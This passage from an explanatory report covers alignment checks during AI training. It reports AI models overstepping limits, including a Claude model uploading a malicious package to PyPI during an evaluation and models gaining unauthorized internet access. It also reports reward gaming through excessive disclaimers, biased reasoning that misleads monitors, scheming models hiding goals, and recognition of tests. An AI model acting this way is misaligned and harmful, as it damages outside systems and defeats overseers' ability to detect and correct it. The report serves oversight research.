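The models became much more politically neutral and kept most of their capabilities. The averages slightly overstate the method's results because they include the neutrality test. Without it, they fall by about 0.5 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger one.

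The effect on safety is less clear. The team reports that refusals barely changed, but the larger model's score on adversarial safety testing dropped by 17 points. The drop may be avoidable, since the project's main model, Thomson-1.0-Large, scored 93.4 on the same test and 97.3 on neutrality.

Thomson Reuters has a stake in these results. It developed the models for legal, tax and journalistic work, presents them as evidence that organizations can adapt open models cheaply, and ran the comparisons itself. The results also mostly concern stated values, and they don't show that late training could remove a habit of cheating that a model learned during long agentic RL.

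### What a late correction might hide

Developers can correct a model's conduct late in development, but they can target only the failures that somebody has noticed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such correction. Staff trying out a model trained for long tasks saw failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring, then restored limited access.

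Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) raises a more serious worry about scheming models, which covertly pursue their own goals. Such a model can escape detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its developers can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other situations. A model might develop hidden goals before it can conceal them well. Later training could then remove the visible signs but leave the goals, so the final checkpoint would look safe even though an earlier one had not.

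Apollo Research is very uncertain but thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training than afterwards. Nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge by itself in a real training run. There is some evidence that late safety training can have uneven effects. In OpenAI's o3 model, it almost eliminated reasoning about oversight on one test and more than doubled it on another.

Repeated corrections carry a related risk. A developer who sees alarming reasoning might add training examples of nicer reasoning, and do the same whenever the problem returns. Each correction may be sensible, but Apollo Research warns that after enough of them the developer is in effect training the model to hide the warning signs. Developers can avoid this if they notice the problem early enough to fix the task that caused it and restart from an earlier checkpoint.

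### The orders developers use

Few developers leave all alignment training until the end, as the Olmo and Nemotron recipes showed. Some finish with RLHF, which should protect a model's manner and refusals in chat but may do little for its behavior in long tasks that use tools.

Beam's developers avoided the question of order by training separate agentic and alignment experts before merging them. But if the agentic expert had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the merged model could have learned to cheat too.

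These models differ in far more than the order of their training, so comparing them can't show which order is best. Anthropic has published a more informative comparison from an investigation into security incidents.

### An investigation across checkpoints

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environments and left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

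Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. The company found no single root cause and does not attribute the behavior to drift. It tested checkpoints from its RL runs in 12 simulated scenarios, and a grader model scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

| Model | Early in RL | Midway | Late or final |
|---|---|---|---|
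| Claude Opus 5 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Mythos 5 with more alignment tasks | – | 5.2 | 2.8 |

Average scores improved during all of these runs, which counts against the idea that RL steadily reduces alignment. But the results don't isolate the effect of capabilities training, because Anthropic had also been adding alignment tasks and fixing faulty ones. A milder form of biased reasoning appeared in about 2–4% of RL episodes for the five models examined, and its rate didn't rise over the runs.

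The two Mythos 5 rows compare models that started from the same checkpoint midway through RL. Anthropic designed the extra alignment tasks to teach appropriate boundaries. In one example, it used a legitimate obstacle to make a capabilities task impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Mythos 5 improved more when it continued training with a broader set of such tasks.

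This supports mixing alignment tasks into RL, especially tasks that resemble the agentic work where problems occur. But it is a single comparison on one kind of misconduct.

Anthropic had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but left them out of the released version's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. That training also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions, and employees found the resulting model much more usable. It scored slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. Alignment tests therefore need to be sensitive enough to distinguish a real decline from normal variation between runs.

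#### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. When Anthropic later simulated such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret because the models correctly described the situation as fake.

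Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left its actions, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

### Rollbacks, freezes and pauses at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes the company's checks on RL itself. In February, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments responsible and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

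By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. It put the flagged environments back only after repairing them. Some faults still got through, in part because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

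After the incidents came to light in July, Anthropic also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape the training environment, and designed it so that training would not reward the model for evading detection. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting manual review or a newer classifier. Anthropic suspects that faulty environments contributed to the incidents but doesn't consider them the only cause.

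### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on August 18 in response to an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to signs that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

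OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Classifiers read a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the activity probably violates a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they should pause it. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

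OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases, though OpenAI calls equal rigor an aspiration for AI. OpenAI also applies the idea earlier, to continuing a training run rather than deploying a finished system.

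The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends checking training data for opportunities to cheat and penalizing models that exploit them. OpenAI also recommends tracking how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and blocking further progress if the rate crosses a threshold. It advises against showing automated graders the model's written reasoning, because rewarding how that reasoning looks could teach the model to hide its intentions.

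OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, OpenAI says only that it holds back such models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and it does not attribute the decision to drift. The document also introduces a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

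Another halt came after a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration on September 20 to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

#### Tracking misconduct over training steps

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the most direct check for drift. During RL, the company tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behavior at successive training steps, and uses the results to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. Training produces far more data than a fixed set of tests, which makes small changes easier to detect. Detecting a rise in misconduct from 0.1% to 0.2% of episodes with conventional statistical confidence would take roughly 23,500 episodes from each checkpoint. A test suite with a few hundred tasks would probably miss the change, but a run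 with 100 million attempts would provide plenty of data.

More data doesn't help if the monitor fails to detect the behavior, and a changing mix of tasks can raise or lower the flag rate even if the model's behavior stays the same. Models may also recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI found that models that often reason about oversight obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable evaluations. This is surprising, because we would expect a model to behave better when it recognizes a test. Still, models that scored better on the evaluation also tended to behave better in real use.

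### Training-run assessments by outsiders

All these checks depend on developers examining their own work. Apollo Research proposes that outside assessors study all of post-training, but its own pre-release assessments have mostly covered nearly finished models. For example, its *A Science of Scheming* describes tests of near-final checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Meta's Muse Spark recognized evaluations more often than any other model Apollo had observed, which makes good results on such tests harder to trust.

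The proposal has three parts, and each needs different access.

| Assessment | What assessors examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluations | Behavior and written reasoning of intermediate checkpoints | Competitors could train on the reasoning if it leaked in bulk |
| Data inspections | SFT data, RL environments, reward models and the model's attempts at tasks | Assessors may learn valuable training methods |
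| Process reviews | Records of what developers saw during training and how they responded | Nobody knows how much corrective training is too much |

The checkpoint tests would mainly cover power-seeking, long-term goals and good behavior that serves only to get the model through training. The grader gap could be another measure. A developer could run the tests itself and return the transcripts to assessors, or let assessors use the checkpoints directly so they could follow up on odd results.

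Apollo suggests piloting data inspection on two checkpoints that are close together in a run but behave very differently, such as those before and after a jump in reasoning about graders. The developer would share only the data used in training between the two checkpoints. This would help assessors tell whether the cause was one broken dataset or a general pressure across hundreds of environments, which would be much harder to fix.

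Apollo argues that developers have little commercial reason to look for scheming that users can't see, and that outsiders can't verify a developer's private findings. Apollo has a stake in the outside assessments it proposes, since it wants to carry them out itself. But its claim that the assessments needn't delay releases is reasonable, because assessors could work while training continues.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest RL run, and Goodfire will analyze models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations. Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would detect an attempt. Its access includes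 selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its two public reports, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions.
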